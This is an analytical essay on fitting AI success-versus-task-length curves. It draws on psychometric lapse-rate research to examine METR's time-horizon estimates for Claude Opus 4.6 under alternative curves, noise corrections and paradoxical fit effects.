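Wichmann and Hill call the free parameter's estimate "not a very good estimator of a subject's true lapse rate", because lapses are rare and only those on easy trials are noticeable in the data. This matters little to them because they want to estimate the threshold and the slope, but it matters to anyone judging an AI system's reliability.

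### When freeing the lapse rate fails

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited*, repeated the exercise and confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes serious bias. In his simulations, however, freeing the lapse rate in the way Wichmann and Hill suggested still left both thresholds and slopes systematically biased.

*The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins's summary of his research, reports that the trouble was greatest when an adaptive procedure chose the stimuli. Many such procedures concentrate on intensities near the threshold, which provide the most information about the threshold and slope but almost none about the lapse rate. If the analyst then estimates the lapse rate as a free parameter, its uncertainty spreads to the other two parameters. This can even make the bias worse, probably partly because a lapse rate can't be negative.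 If the true rate is zero, every error in its estimate is upward, so the resulting errors in the slope don't average out.

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a help page for Prins and Frederick Kingdom's Palamedes Toolbox software, gives an example with 3,000 simulated trials, far more than most experiments have. The simulated observer never lapses and has a threshold of 0 and a slope of 1. It completes 600 trials at each of five intensities from −1 to 1, and even at the highest intensity it is right only about 87% of the time. After fitting, the most probable combination of parameters is a threshold of −0.29, a slope of 1.27 and a lapse rate of 6.6%.

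This fitted curve is within one percentage point of the true one at all five intensities. At an untested intensity of 5, the true curve gives 99.7% correct and the fitted curve gives 93.4%. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates was barely narrower than under the prior.

### Two ceilings that fit the same middle

The same thing happens on a success curve. Suppose one AI system has a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 0.60 and a 50% horizon of two hours. Another has a ceiling of 95% and a steeper slope of 0.64, and reaches half its ceiling at 2 hours 27 minutes.

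| Human time | Success, ceiling 100%, slope 0.60 | Success, ceiling 95%, slope 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| 1 minute | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| 15 minutes | 77.7% | 77.1% |
| 30 minutes | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| 1 hour | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 hours | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 hours | 39.8% | 40.1% |
| 8 hours | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| 16 hours | 22.3% | 22.0% |

For tasks between 15 minutes and 16 hours long, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator who spread independent runs evenly over the seven task lengths in that range would need roughly 50,000 runs in total to separate the curves by two standard errors. On three-second tasks, fewer than 100 independent runs would be enough, because the first system would fail about 1% of them and the second between 5% and 6%.

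The reason is visible in the formula for a failure. Without guessing, an observer fails a trial with probability

λ + (1 − λ)(1 − F)

The first term, λ, is the lapse rate, and the second is the chance of failing for lack of ability. When F is around one half, raising λ by a few points increases failures slightly, and a small change in the threshold and slope can cancel the increase. When F is almost 1, the second term is close to zero, so changing the threshold or slope has little effect. Nearly all failures are then lapses, and the failure rate is approximately λ.

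The two curves bend slightly differently in the middle range, so data there carry a little information about the ceiling, but only if the underlying curve is exactly logistic. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2005), in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, found that when the fitted curve had a different shape from the one that generated the data, the estimates of every parameter except the threshold were wrong. If an analyst assumes only that success falls as tasks get longer, the middle of the curve shows only that the ceiling is somewhere between the highest success rate observed there and 100%.

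### Trials that only a lapse can spoil

Palamedes Toolbox therefore recommends "free trials", which use an intensity so high that any error is almost certainly a lapse. These trials narrow down the lapse rate, which also improves the estimates of threshold and slope. Prins's adaptive method, psi-marginal, adds them automatically, but only when they are the most efficient way to reduce uncertainty about the threshold or slope. In the 2026 comparison by Chopin and colleagues, psi-marginal and a close variant performed best in every scenario.

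An experimenter who wants to estimate the lapse rate itself needs many more easy trials than that. *ALINE* (2025) presents a machine-learning method that chooses each stimulus according to which parameters the experimenter wants to estimate. It selected stimuli near the threshold when the targets were the threshold and slope, and very easy stimuli at the extremes when the targets were the guess and lapse rates. QUEST+, an established adaptive method, estimated the guess and lapse rates less well because it kept using trials to estimate the threshold and slope.

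A few easy trials give only a crude estimate of the lapse rate. *Psychophysics with children*, which examined how inattention affects threshold estimates, used 16 catch trials (very easy trials that check attention). It equates one error with a lapse rate of 12.5% and two with 25%, since a child who lapses still guesses right half the time. Most participants made no errors, but a child who lapsed on one trial in eight would still make none about 36% of the time. Lapses are easier to detect in AI evaluations because most benchmark tasks can't be passed by guessing, so a lapse nearly always shows up as a failure.

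Errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment can come from lapses, but also from poor sensitivity or a stimulus range too narrow to reach the asymptote. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only errors at the asymptote as lapses, and it includes lapse parameters in a fit only where a formal model comparison supports them.

This is a serious difficulty for AI success curves, which are very shallow. For Wichmann and Hill's simulated observer, raising the stimulus from the threshold to 2.2 times the threshold increases F from 50% to 99.9%. On a logistic success curve with a slope of 0.60, the same improvement requires a task 100,000 times shorter. If the 50% horizon is two hours, that task would take a person less than a tenth of a second.

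So if the logistic curve is right, a benchmark can't contain any free trials, and even three-second tasks have a 0.9% failure rate from lack of ability. An evaluator may reasonably reject that conclusion, since picking out the shell script from four file names is plainly within the ability of a system that completes half of all two-hour tasks. But the evaluator then has to judge from the task itself that a failure there is a slip, because this can't be inferred from the fitted curve.

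If adding easy trials is impractical, Palamedes Toolbox suggests assuming that an observer lapses equally often in all conditions and estimating one lapse rate from all of them. Another option is a hierarchical model, which uses data from all observers to inform each one's estimate. Both methods use more trials to estimate the ceiling, and work better if some of those trials are easy.

### Where benchmark tasks differ from stimuli

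In a vision experiment, the computer that draws the pattern also records which display contains it, so the answer key has no errors. The experimenter can show the same stimulus 160 times, and if the observer misses it three times, those failures are the observer's. A benchmark's short tasks are different questions that take people about the same time, so three failures may come from the tasks rather than the AI system.

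Running each short task many times doesn't make up for this, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. The comparison of 99.1% with 94.4% success above assumed independent runs, so a benchmark would need close to 100 different three-second tasks, all with correct answer keys. Even then, the estimated ceiling would apply only to the kinds of short task in the sample.

Palamedes Toolbox's assumption of a shared ceiling is plausible for one person, because a lapse by definition doesn't depend on the stimulus. For several AI systems, a shared ceiling would be appropriate for errors in the answer key, which affect them all, but it would hide differences in how often each system slips.

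Lapses may not be a fixed trait even in people. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) presents a theory in which observers pay more attention when more is at stake, so higher incentives reduce lapses and make the curve steeper. Across four incentive levels in its numerical example, the fitted lower lapse rate fell from 21% to 1% while the threshold stayed at about 0.5. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* offers another explanation, in which the influence of earlier trials produces errors that look like lapses. Trial history should matter less for AI systems if each run starts afresh, but changes in attention might matter more. If a system checks its work more carefully with a larger computing budget, a ceiling measured with one budget won't hold for another.

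Finally, the psychometric function assumes that a stronger stimulus never makes the task harder, which is sometimes false in vision. People judge depth from the small difference between the images in their two eyes, and they stop perceiving depth when the difference is too large. Chopin and colleagues simulated such observers and found that every method that assumed a steadily rising curve had a median threshold error above 4,000%. Allowing the curve to fall again brought the error below 5%. Success curves can have a similar dip at the shortest tasks if several of them are mislabelled or unusually hard for AI systems. A lower ceiling would not fit that dip, because it would also lower the predicted success rate on slightly longer tasks that the system handles well.

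## Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks: eleven alternative success curves

METR's standard success curve has no lapse rate, so a failure on an easy task can flatten the whole curve, as in the vision experiments. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry measured how much this matters by refitting METR's results with eleven other curves. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of about 12 hours was the longest METR had measured at that point. This put it closest to the end of the task suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

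### Why failures on short tasks flatten the curve

A logistic curve has thin tails, so its predicted failure rate soon becomes tiny as tasks get shorter. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that are wrong. In Barry's example, the curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of tasks and the system achieves 90%. If there are ten such tasks and the system fails one, the log-likelihood is −6.9 with the 99.9% prediction and −3.3 with a 90% one. The lower prediction makes the results about 39 times as probable, so fitting will move the curve toward it even if that adds many small errors on longer tasks.

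The effect on the slope depends on how short the failed task is. For a single run, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is

(S − p) ln(h/t)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a failure on a three-second task pulls the slope down with a force of 9.5. A success on a one-hour task pulls it up with a force of only 0.46. With equal weights, it takes about 21 such successes to offset the one failure.

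A shallower slope raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks, so any reasonable curve has to pass near that point. With a slope of 0.9, its 50% horizon is 7.7 hours and its 80% horizon is 99 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 12.3 hours and the 80% horizon is 73 minutes.

Results on very long tasks could constrain the curve, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so the curve's slope is still poorly constrained.

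A few long tasks can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its 50% horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. That range had only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

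### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own software made all the curves too shallow. Instead of maximizing the likelihood alone, it maximized

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization, and they use it to stop a model from following noise in the data. This one pulled every slope towards zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success.

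METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The old penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, and for earlier systems the correction changed the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. For weak systems, the penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizon as well. Most of these systems' results lie on the opposite side of the 50% point from those of recent systems, so flattening the curve lowers their 50% horizon instead of raising it.

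If the slopes need shrinking, it is more sensible to shrink them towards their average than towards zero. Barry tried this and found that predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the shrinkage grew stronger. In the limit, every AI system has the same slope, which is one of the eleven alternatives.

### The eleven curves

| Alternative | Change from the standard fit | Success rate on the easiest tasks |
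|---|---|---|
| Fixed-slope logistic | One slope for all AI systems | Approaches 100% |
| Logistic with ceiling | Multiplies every prediction by 0.995 | Approaches 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Also allows runs at one task to be correlated | Approaches 99.5% |
| Cauchy | Curve with very thick tails | Approaches 100% very slowly |
| Weibull | Survival curve | Approaches 100% |
| Least-squares logistic | Minimizes squared error | Approaches 100% |
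| Least-squares Cauchy | Thick tails and squared error | Approaches 100% very slowly |
| Local linear (LOESS) | Fits a line to nearby tasks | Follows the data |
| Monotone spline | Smooth curve that never rises with task length | Follows the data |
| Isotonic | Any curve that never rises with task length | Follows the data |
| Rolling average | Averages tasks within a factor of two in length | Follows the data |

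With a fixed slope, a system's best-fitting horizon is the one at which the weighted total of predicted successes equals that of observed successes. Which tasks the system solved matters only through this total, so a failure on a three-second task counts the same as a failure on an equally weighted three-hour task. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the growth trend in METR's horizons using a constant slope of 0.7 and each system's overall accuracy, without information about which tasks it had solved.

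This alternative changes the Opus 4.6 results considerably. Working back from the noise-adjusted figures in Barry's METR note gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes. These horizons imply a shared slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.59 when Opus 4.6 has its own slope.

### A ceiling set by hand

The logistic with a ceiling is the curve from the lapse-rate examples with the ceiling fixed in advance. Barry set the ceiling at 99.5% by hand, based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, and says the exact value was not carefully considered. The fit therefore provides no evidence of how often Opus 4.6 fails trivial tasks. AI systems may fail them more or less often than people do, and the rate may differ between systems.

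The 99.5% ceiling reduces the influence of failures on short tasks. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, raising the standard curve's slope from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the predicted failure rate on a three-second task from 0.32% to 0.018%, which makes an observed failure 18 times less probable. With the ceiling, the same change lowers the rate only from about 0.82% to 0.52%, so one failure is much weaker evidence against the steeper slope.

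Even so, the ceiling barely changed the horizons. The same calculation from the noise-adjusted figures gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the standard curve, and an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes, compared with 70. Barry's edit to the data, which left only successes on tasks under 15 minutes, had a much larger effect, lowering the 50% horizon to nine hours. The ceiling probably had less effect because Opus 4.6 failed short tasks more often than one time in 200, or failed tasks of several minutes, where a 99.5% ceiling matters less.

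The beta-binomial version also allows for correlation between repeated runs of the same task. It draws each task's success probability from a beta distribution around the curve's prediction, p. Barry set the variance of that distribution to 0.1 × p(1 − p), which gives a correlation of 0.1 between runs. Eight runs of a task then carry as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

That correction is probably too weak. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 got the same result on every run. If its success rates on the other tasks were near 50%, the correlation between runs was about two-thirds, and eight runs give only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The figure of 0.1 was an assumption, as was the ceiling.

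### Thick tails and survival curves

The Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, has no ceiling below 100%, but it approaches 100% so slowly that within the range of a benchmark it behaves almost as if it had one. If it passes through 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 70 minutes, it predicts a failure rate of 5.6% on three-second tasks. The logistic curve through the same two points predicts 0.3%. A thick tail can therefore accommodate failures on easy tasks without an extra parameter, but it also determines how often they occur, and 5.6% is high for tasks such as picking out a file name.

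The Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), comes from survival analysis and treats an AI system's failure as a death. When fitted through the same two points, it predicts a 0.7% failure rate on three-second tasks, nearly as low as the logistic's. It also gives similar horizons for Opus 4.6, about 11 hours 10 minutes at 50% and 68 minutes at 80%.

A Weibull curve with κ below 1 has a falling hazard, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that this is not evidence that AI systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, as some readers have inferred, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards has the same shape. Failures on the hard tasks come early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones. In one simulation every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted κ was 0.532. A good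 Weibull fit therefore describes success across different tasks and can't be used to infer what happens during any one of them.

### Least squares and curves without a formula

Changing the measure of fit is another way to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. If the standard curve predicts 99.9% success and the system fails, the log-likelihood penalty is 6.9, more than four times the penalty for a failure when the curve predicts 80%. The corresponding squared errors are 1.00 and 0.64. The squared error for one run can't exceed 1, however confident the prediction, so failures on easy tasks do less to flatten the curve in the two least-squares fits.

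The remaining four alternatives have no fixed formula for the curve. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) had already said that a monotone spline would be better than the two-parameter logistic, which can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. METR had kept the logistic partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand, and partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought. Barry fitted a monotone spline with 15 knots to each system on its own, whereas Nguyen and Fithian share their spline across 26 AI systems.

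Isotonic regression also drops the requirement of smoothness. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, takes the observed success rates in order of task length. Wherever the rate rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and replaces their rates with the weighted average, repeating until no rises remain. If four equal groups of tasks have success rates of 90%, 100%, 100% and 70%, the first three merge and the fitted rates become 97%, 97%, 97% and 70%. The fit has a plateau at 97% even though the model has no ceiling parameter. Like an estimated ceiling, this plateau is ambiguous, because faulty tasks in the first group would produce the same plateau as slips.

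LOESS and the rolling average don't have to be monotone, so they can show the dip at the shortest tasks. At each task length, LOESS fits a line to the nearest half of the data and gives the closest tasks the most weight. But with such local methods, distant tasks don't help locate the 50% point. For this reason, a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* who refitted METR's data with local linear regression got somewhat wider confidence intervals than METR, though the overall trend was similar.

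### How far the results differ

For Opus 4.6, the methods' 50% horizons vary by a factor of about 1.5 and their 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the standard curve is near one end of the range on both measures. The choice of curve generally affects other systems' horizons less.

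Barry tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve to a system's results on the other families, and predicting the system's success on the missing one. Leaving out whole families matters because a system's results on one task can help predict its results on a very similar task. The fixed-slope logistic did best on both squared error and log-likelihood. LOESS, the Weibull curve, the standard logistic and the logistic with a ceiling all did about equally well. Barry concludes that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

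The tie between the last two is weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the standard curve predicts 99.7% success on three-second tasks, and multiplying by a ceiling of 0.995 lowers this to 99.2%. Even if a system failed 2% of such tasks, the ceiling would improve the expected log-likelihood of 66 independent results by only about 0.9. The results would then be about 2.5 times as probable with the ceiling as without it, a difference that chance can easily hide.

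Changing the set of tasks matters more than changing the curve. Barry repeated the standard fit without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, and the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from removing the five public machine learning research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run at three of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded on 0%, 25% and 50% of runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the successes are legitimate.

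Adding long tasks also narrows the uncertainty more than using a better curve does. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 in the current suite. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

### A free ceiling of 70%

None of the eleven alternatives estimates a ceiling as a parameter. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* did estimate one, by fitting a four-parameter curve with a free top and bottom to the average success rate across AI systems on each task in METR's older suite. The fitted top was slightly above 100% when the single-step tasks of a few seconds were included and 70% when they were excluded. The fitted bottom was slightly below zero in both cases.

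A success rate cannot be above 100% or below zero, so the fitting procedure evidently did not limit the asymptotes. The drop to 70% has a different cause. Without the shortest tasks, the top of the curve is extrapolated from tasks of a minute or more, where changes in threshold, slope and ceiling can offset one another. The commenter thought the 70% fit looked terrible and had not closely checked the code, which an AI system wrote.

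Even a well-determined ceiling on this curve would not give a slip rate, because the curve averages strong AI systems with much weaker ones that lack the ability to do many of the tasks. The average on easy tasks could be 70% even if the best system never slips.

### Errors in the human times

All these curves treat each task's length as known. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. If the errors are log-normal, 80% would be within a factor of about five.

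Errors of this size can make failures on hard tasks look like slips. If a task recorded at ten minutes really takes three hours, a failure on it looks like carelessness. The timing error would then lower the fitted ceiling and make the system appear less reliable than it is. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems.

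A simple check is to cap all task lengths at eight hours. This lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Barry also used a more general method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, which makes the data noisier on purpose and works backwards from the effect:

1. Estimate the existing noise. Barry used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time for one human attempt, less for the average of several, and 1.05 for an estimated length. The single-step tasks got no noise.
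2. Multiply the task lengths by random errors whose variance is λ times the existing variance, and refit the curve. Barry did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit the relation (noisy horizon)/(observed horizon) = e^(bλ), where b measures how fast the horizon grows with added noise.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the noise already present. The adjusted horizon is the observed one times e^(−b).

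For Opus 4.6 and the standard curve, the adjustment lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, so b is about 0.45. Adding as much noise variance as the data already contain would therefore raise the horizon by about 56% on average, with a 95% range across individual simulations from no change to a 150% increase.

The table gives results for the full suite. The unadjusted figures for all but the standard curve were calculated from the adjusted horizons and the percentage changes, so they are approximate.

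| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, noise-adjusted | 80% horizon | 80%, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 77 min | 85 min |
| Fixed-slope logistic | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 68 min | 74 min |
| LOESS | – | none | 67 min | 83 min |

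LOESS has no adjusted 50% horizon because some of the noisier fits never crossed 50%. The other four curves agree much better after the adjustment. The fixed-slope logistic changes least, probably because noise in the task lengths can't flatten one system's curve on its own. Its lower unadjusted 50% horizon may therefore have been closer to the truth than the others, but all four adjustments use the same noise model, which could be wrong.

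SIMEX depends on the accuracy of that noise model. Korenblit, a data science student who built a measurement-error model for METR's data, found that human timing errors have heavier tails than a log-normal distribution, so very large errors are more common than Barry's simulations assume. In Korenblit's model, however, increasing the assumed noise in the estimated lengths made little difference to the results.

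Barry's simulations assume classical error, in which the recorded length is the true length multiplied by noise. Under Berkson error, the true length varies around the recorded one, as it might if an expert assigned the same typical time to every task of a given type. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies Barry's noise model to its own estimates and warns that under Berkson error SIMEX would show the same pattern but overcorrect. For a logistic curve, symmetric Berkson error on the logarithmic scale flattens the slope but doesn't move the 50% point, so cutting the 50% horizon by 36% would introduce an error.

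Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did in November 2026, raises the horizons by 28–47%. Combining this with the 36% reduction would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to its original horizon. This estimate is rough because the two corrections may overlap. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

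The horizon doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor scales every horizon equally and doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy tasks, and the doubling time could change. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

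## How better results can lower a reported horizon

In METR's March 2026 note, Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left the results on longer tasks unchanged. The edited results are therefore at least as good as the real ones on every task, but METR's standard fit lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

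The three-hour drop is small compared with the horizon's 95% confidence interval, which spans about 60 hours. But that interval reflects the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and both systems here are scored on the same tasks. On a leaderboard sorted by 50% horizon, the improved system would rank below the original.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, pointed out in METR's January 2026 note that better results on tasks at a system's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon.

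### Which successes lower the curve

Let x = ln t be the logarithm of a task's length. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success are a straight line in x:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − βx

Maximum likelihood chooses a and β so that the sum of S − p and the sum of x(S − p) over all the results are both zero, where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Changing a failure at length x₁ to a success adds 1 to the first sum and x₁ to the second, so a and β have to change until both sums are zero again.

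How far it moves depends on how much information each result carries, which is p(1 − p) multiplied by any weight the task has. Information is greatest where success is a coin flip and almost zero where success is nearly certain. Let W be the total information, and let m and s² be the mean and variance of x when each task counts in proportion to its information. The success then raises the whole line by 1/W and tilts it around m. At any other length x₀, the log-odds change by approximately

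(1/W) × [1 + (x₁ − m)(x₀ − m)/s²]

The change is negative when

(x₁ − m)(x₀ − m) < −s²

A success at one length can therefore lower the curve at another only if the two lengths are on opposite sides of m and far enough from it. Apart from scaling, the expression is an entry of the hat matrix, a standard tool for measuring how one observation affects the fit at another. *Diagnostics for Generalized Linear Model* gives the matrix for this class of models. The rule is exact for very small changes. Breheny notes in course slides on regression that such one-step approximations are usually good for larger changes but can be far off when one point has a very large influence.

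An example with only two task lengths needs no approximation, because the curve passes exactly through both success rates. Suppose a system attempts equal numbers of one-minute and four-hour tasks, and another attempts equal numbers of one-hour and eight-hour tasks:

| Results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at 1 minute, 60% at 4 hours | 13.8 hours | 12 minutes |
| 98% at 1 minute, 60% at 4 hours | 7.6 hours | 51 minutes |
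| 70% at 1 hour, 20% at 8 hours | 2.2 hours | 36 minutes |
| 70% at 1 hour, 30% at 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 31 minutes |

The first system improves on one-minute tasks, and its 50% horizon falls by almost half. The curve must still pass through 60% at four hours, so raising its short end makes it steeper, and it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. In the original data, m corresponds to 54 minutes and s² is 6.0. One-minute tasks are 4.0 below m and the 50% horizon is 2.7 above it, so the product of these two offsets is about −10.9, well below −s². The second system, an example of Kwa's case, improves on tasks at its 20% horizon, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

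### Why only Opus 4.6 lost so much

If a suite covered all task lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale, m would equal the logarithm of the 50% horizon, because information is greatest there and falls equally on both sides. The term x₀ − m would then be zero at the 50% horizon, so no single success could lower that horizon. The 80% horizon would fall only after successes on tasks that the system had less than a 9% chance of solving.

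A suite limit breaks this balance because the tasks that would have provided information above the 50% horizon do not exist, so m moves towards shorter tasks. The table shows the size of this effect for three systems, assuming tasks are spread evenly from one second to 30 hours. METR's suite only roughly fits this assumption, and the slopes for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from fits that METR published before it corrected the regularization mistake.

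| AI system | 50% horizon | Task length at m | Successes that lower the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 28 min | On tasks under 4 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 20 min | On tasks under 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 2 h 7 min | On tasks under 12 minutes |

For Opus 4.6, nearly every failure that Barry changed to a success was on a task short enough that the extra success lowers the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, extra successes on tasks between two and 15 minutes raise the horizon and partly offset the reduction from shorter tasks. For GPT-5, almost no task is short enough for an extra success to lower the horizon. This agrees with Barry's finding that the edit substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, which he attributed to that model's position near the end of the suite.

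Longer tasks would move m back towards the 50% horizon. The far longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should therefore reduce the problem for a system like Opus 4.6. The problem would return once a stronger system approached the new limit.

### The same paradox in tests of two abilities

Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009) showed a similar effect in *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*. When a test measures several abilities at once, a correct answer can lower the estimate of one of those abilities. Maximum-likelihood estimates are guaranteed to behave this way in linearly compensatory models, where the log-odds of a right answer are a weighted sum of the abilities.

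Suppose a test has reading questions and word problems that need both reading and arithmetic. A student gets half of the word problems right. If the student then answers one more reading question correctly, the estimate of reading ability goes up. Less arithmetic ability is then enough to explain the same results on the word problems, so the arithmetic estimate goes down. *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results* (van Rijn and Rijmen, 2012) identifies this as "explaining away", a familiar pattern in probability networks in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely.

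METR's curve has the same mathematical form. The intercept a and slope β act as two abilities, and a task's length determines how they combine. The analogy is imperfect because a horizon is calculated from both parameters and isn't itself one of the abilities. But in both cases, the effect arises because two quantities jointly account for each success.

*Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Finkelman, Hooker and Wang, 2010) reports that the effect also occurs in an operational test designed to measure two abilities. A substantial percentage of results were paradoxical when the prior treated the abilities as uncorrelated. Assuming a positive correlation made them less common but did not eliminate them. Hooker and colleagues questioned whether multidimensional models should determine scores in high-stakes tests, since a student could reasonably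 complain about losing marks for a right answer.

### Fits that never penalize a success

If the slope is fixed in advance, a system's horizon depends only on the weighted total of its successes. An extra success on a task of any length raises that total, and so raises the horizon. Barry's edit would raise the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 by the same percentage.

Barry's fixed-slope curve differs slightly because he estimated the common slope from all systems' results. One system's success can still change that slope a little, along with every other system's horizon. But if 20 systems provide equal amounts of information, the threshold in the rule changes from −s² to −20s², and no task in METR's suite is nearly short enough to lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The spline that Nguyen and Fithian share across systems provides similar protection.

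Isotonic regression avoids the problem without assuming any slope. The logistic curve is monotone too, in the sense that its predicted success never rises with task length. But this does not ensure that better results never lower the curve. Isotonic regression has both properties, as a formula for its fitted values makes clear. Dai, Song and colleagues (2019), in *The bias of isotonic regression*, give the version for rising curves. For success rates y₁, y₂, …, yₙ in order of increasing task length, the falling version is

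fitᵢ = min over j ≤ i of [ max over k ≥ i of average(yⱼ, …, yₖ) ]

To find the fitted value at task i, one takes the highest average over all end points k for each starting task j at or before i, and then the lowest of these values. If any success rate goes up, every average that includes it goes up and the others stay the same, so neither the maximums nor their minimum can fall. The fitted curve is therefore at least as high as before at every length, and no horizon can get shorter.

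*Approximation, characterization, and continuity of multivariate monotonic regression functions* (2020) proves the same property for much more general orderings, including those that rank tasks on several dimensions of difficulty. *Isotonic regression with unknown permutations* (2020) also shows that the fitted values never move by more than the largest change in the data. So if a system passes one more of its eight runs at a task, no point on the isotonic curve rises by more than 12.5 percentage points.

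The guarantee requires fixed weights. Suppose a system passes three of eight runs at one task and all eight at a slightly longer one. If each run counts equally, isotonic regression pools the two tasks at 11/16, or 68.8%. Eight more runs at the shorter task then raise the system's success rate there from 3/8 (37.5%) to 8/16 (50%). The pooled rate still falls to 16/24, or 66.7%, because the weaker task now has more weight. METR's weights depend on the size of the task family, not the number of runs, so its data would meet the condition.

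### Whether a ceiling helps

Fixing a ceiling in advance weakens this effect but does not remove it. For METR's standard curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a ceiling of 99.5% reduces the influence of a three-second result to 39% of what it would be without a ceiling, and a ceiling of 98% reduces it to 14%. Both factors are positive, so a success that tilts the curve in the direction that lowers the horizon still does so.

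Estimating the ceiling from the data helps more when the better results are on the very easiest tasks. Suppose results on three-second tasks put the ceiling at 95%, and a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks. The curve through these points has a 50% horizon of 6.8 hours. If better results on the three-second tasks raise the ceiling to 99%, the 50% horizon rises to 7.0 hours instead of falling.

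With the ceiling still at 95%, raising success on the one-hour tasks from 80% to 85% lowers the 50% horizon from 6.8 hours to 5.8. These tasks are hard enough to affect the slope, and the ceiling parameter does not stop the curve from becoming steeper.

Even the improvement on three-second tasks lowers the 70% horizon slightly, from 132 minutes to 129, because the curve must still pass through the results at one hour and four hours and now bends differently between them. Fitting the ceiling as a free parameter therefore protects the 50% horizon from most changes in the slip rate, but better results can still lower a horizon.

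### The price of an isotonic fit

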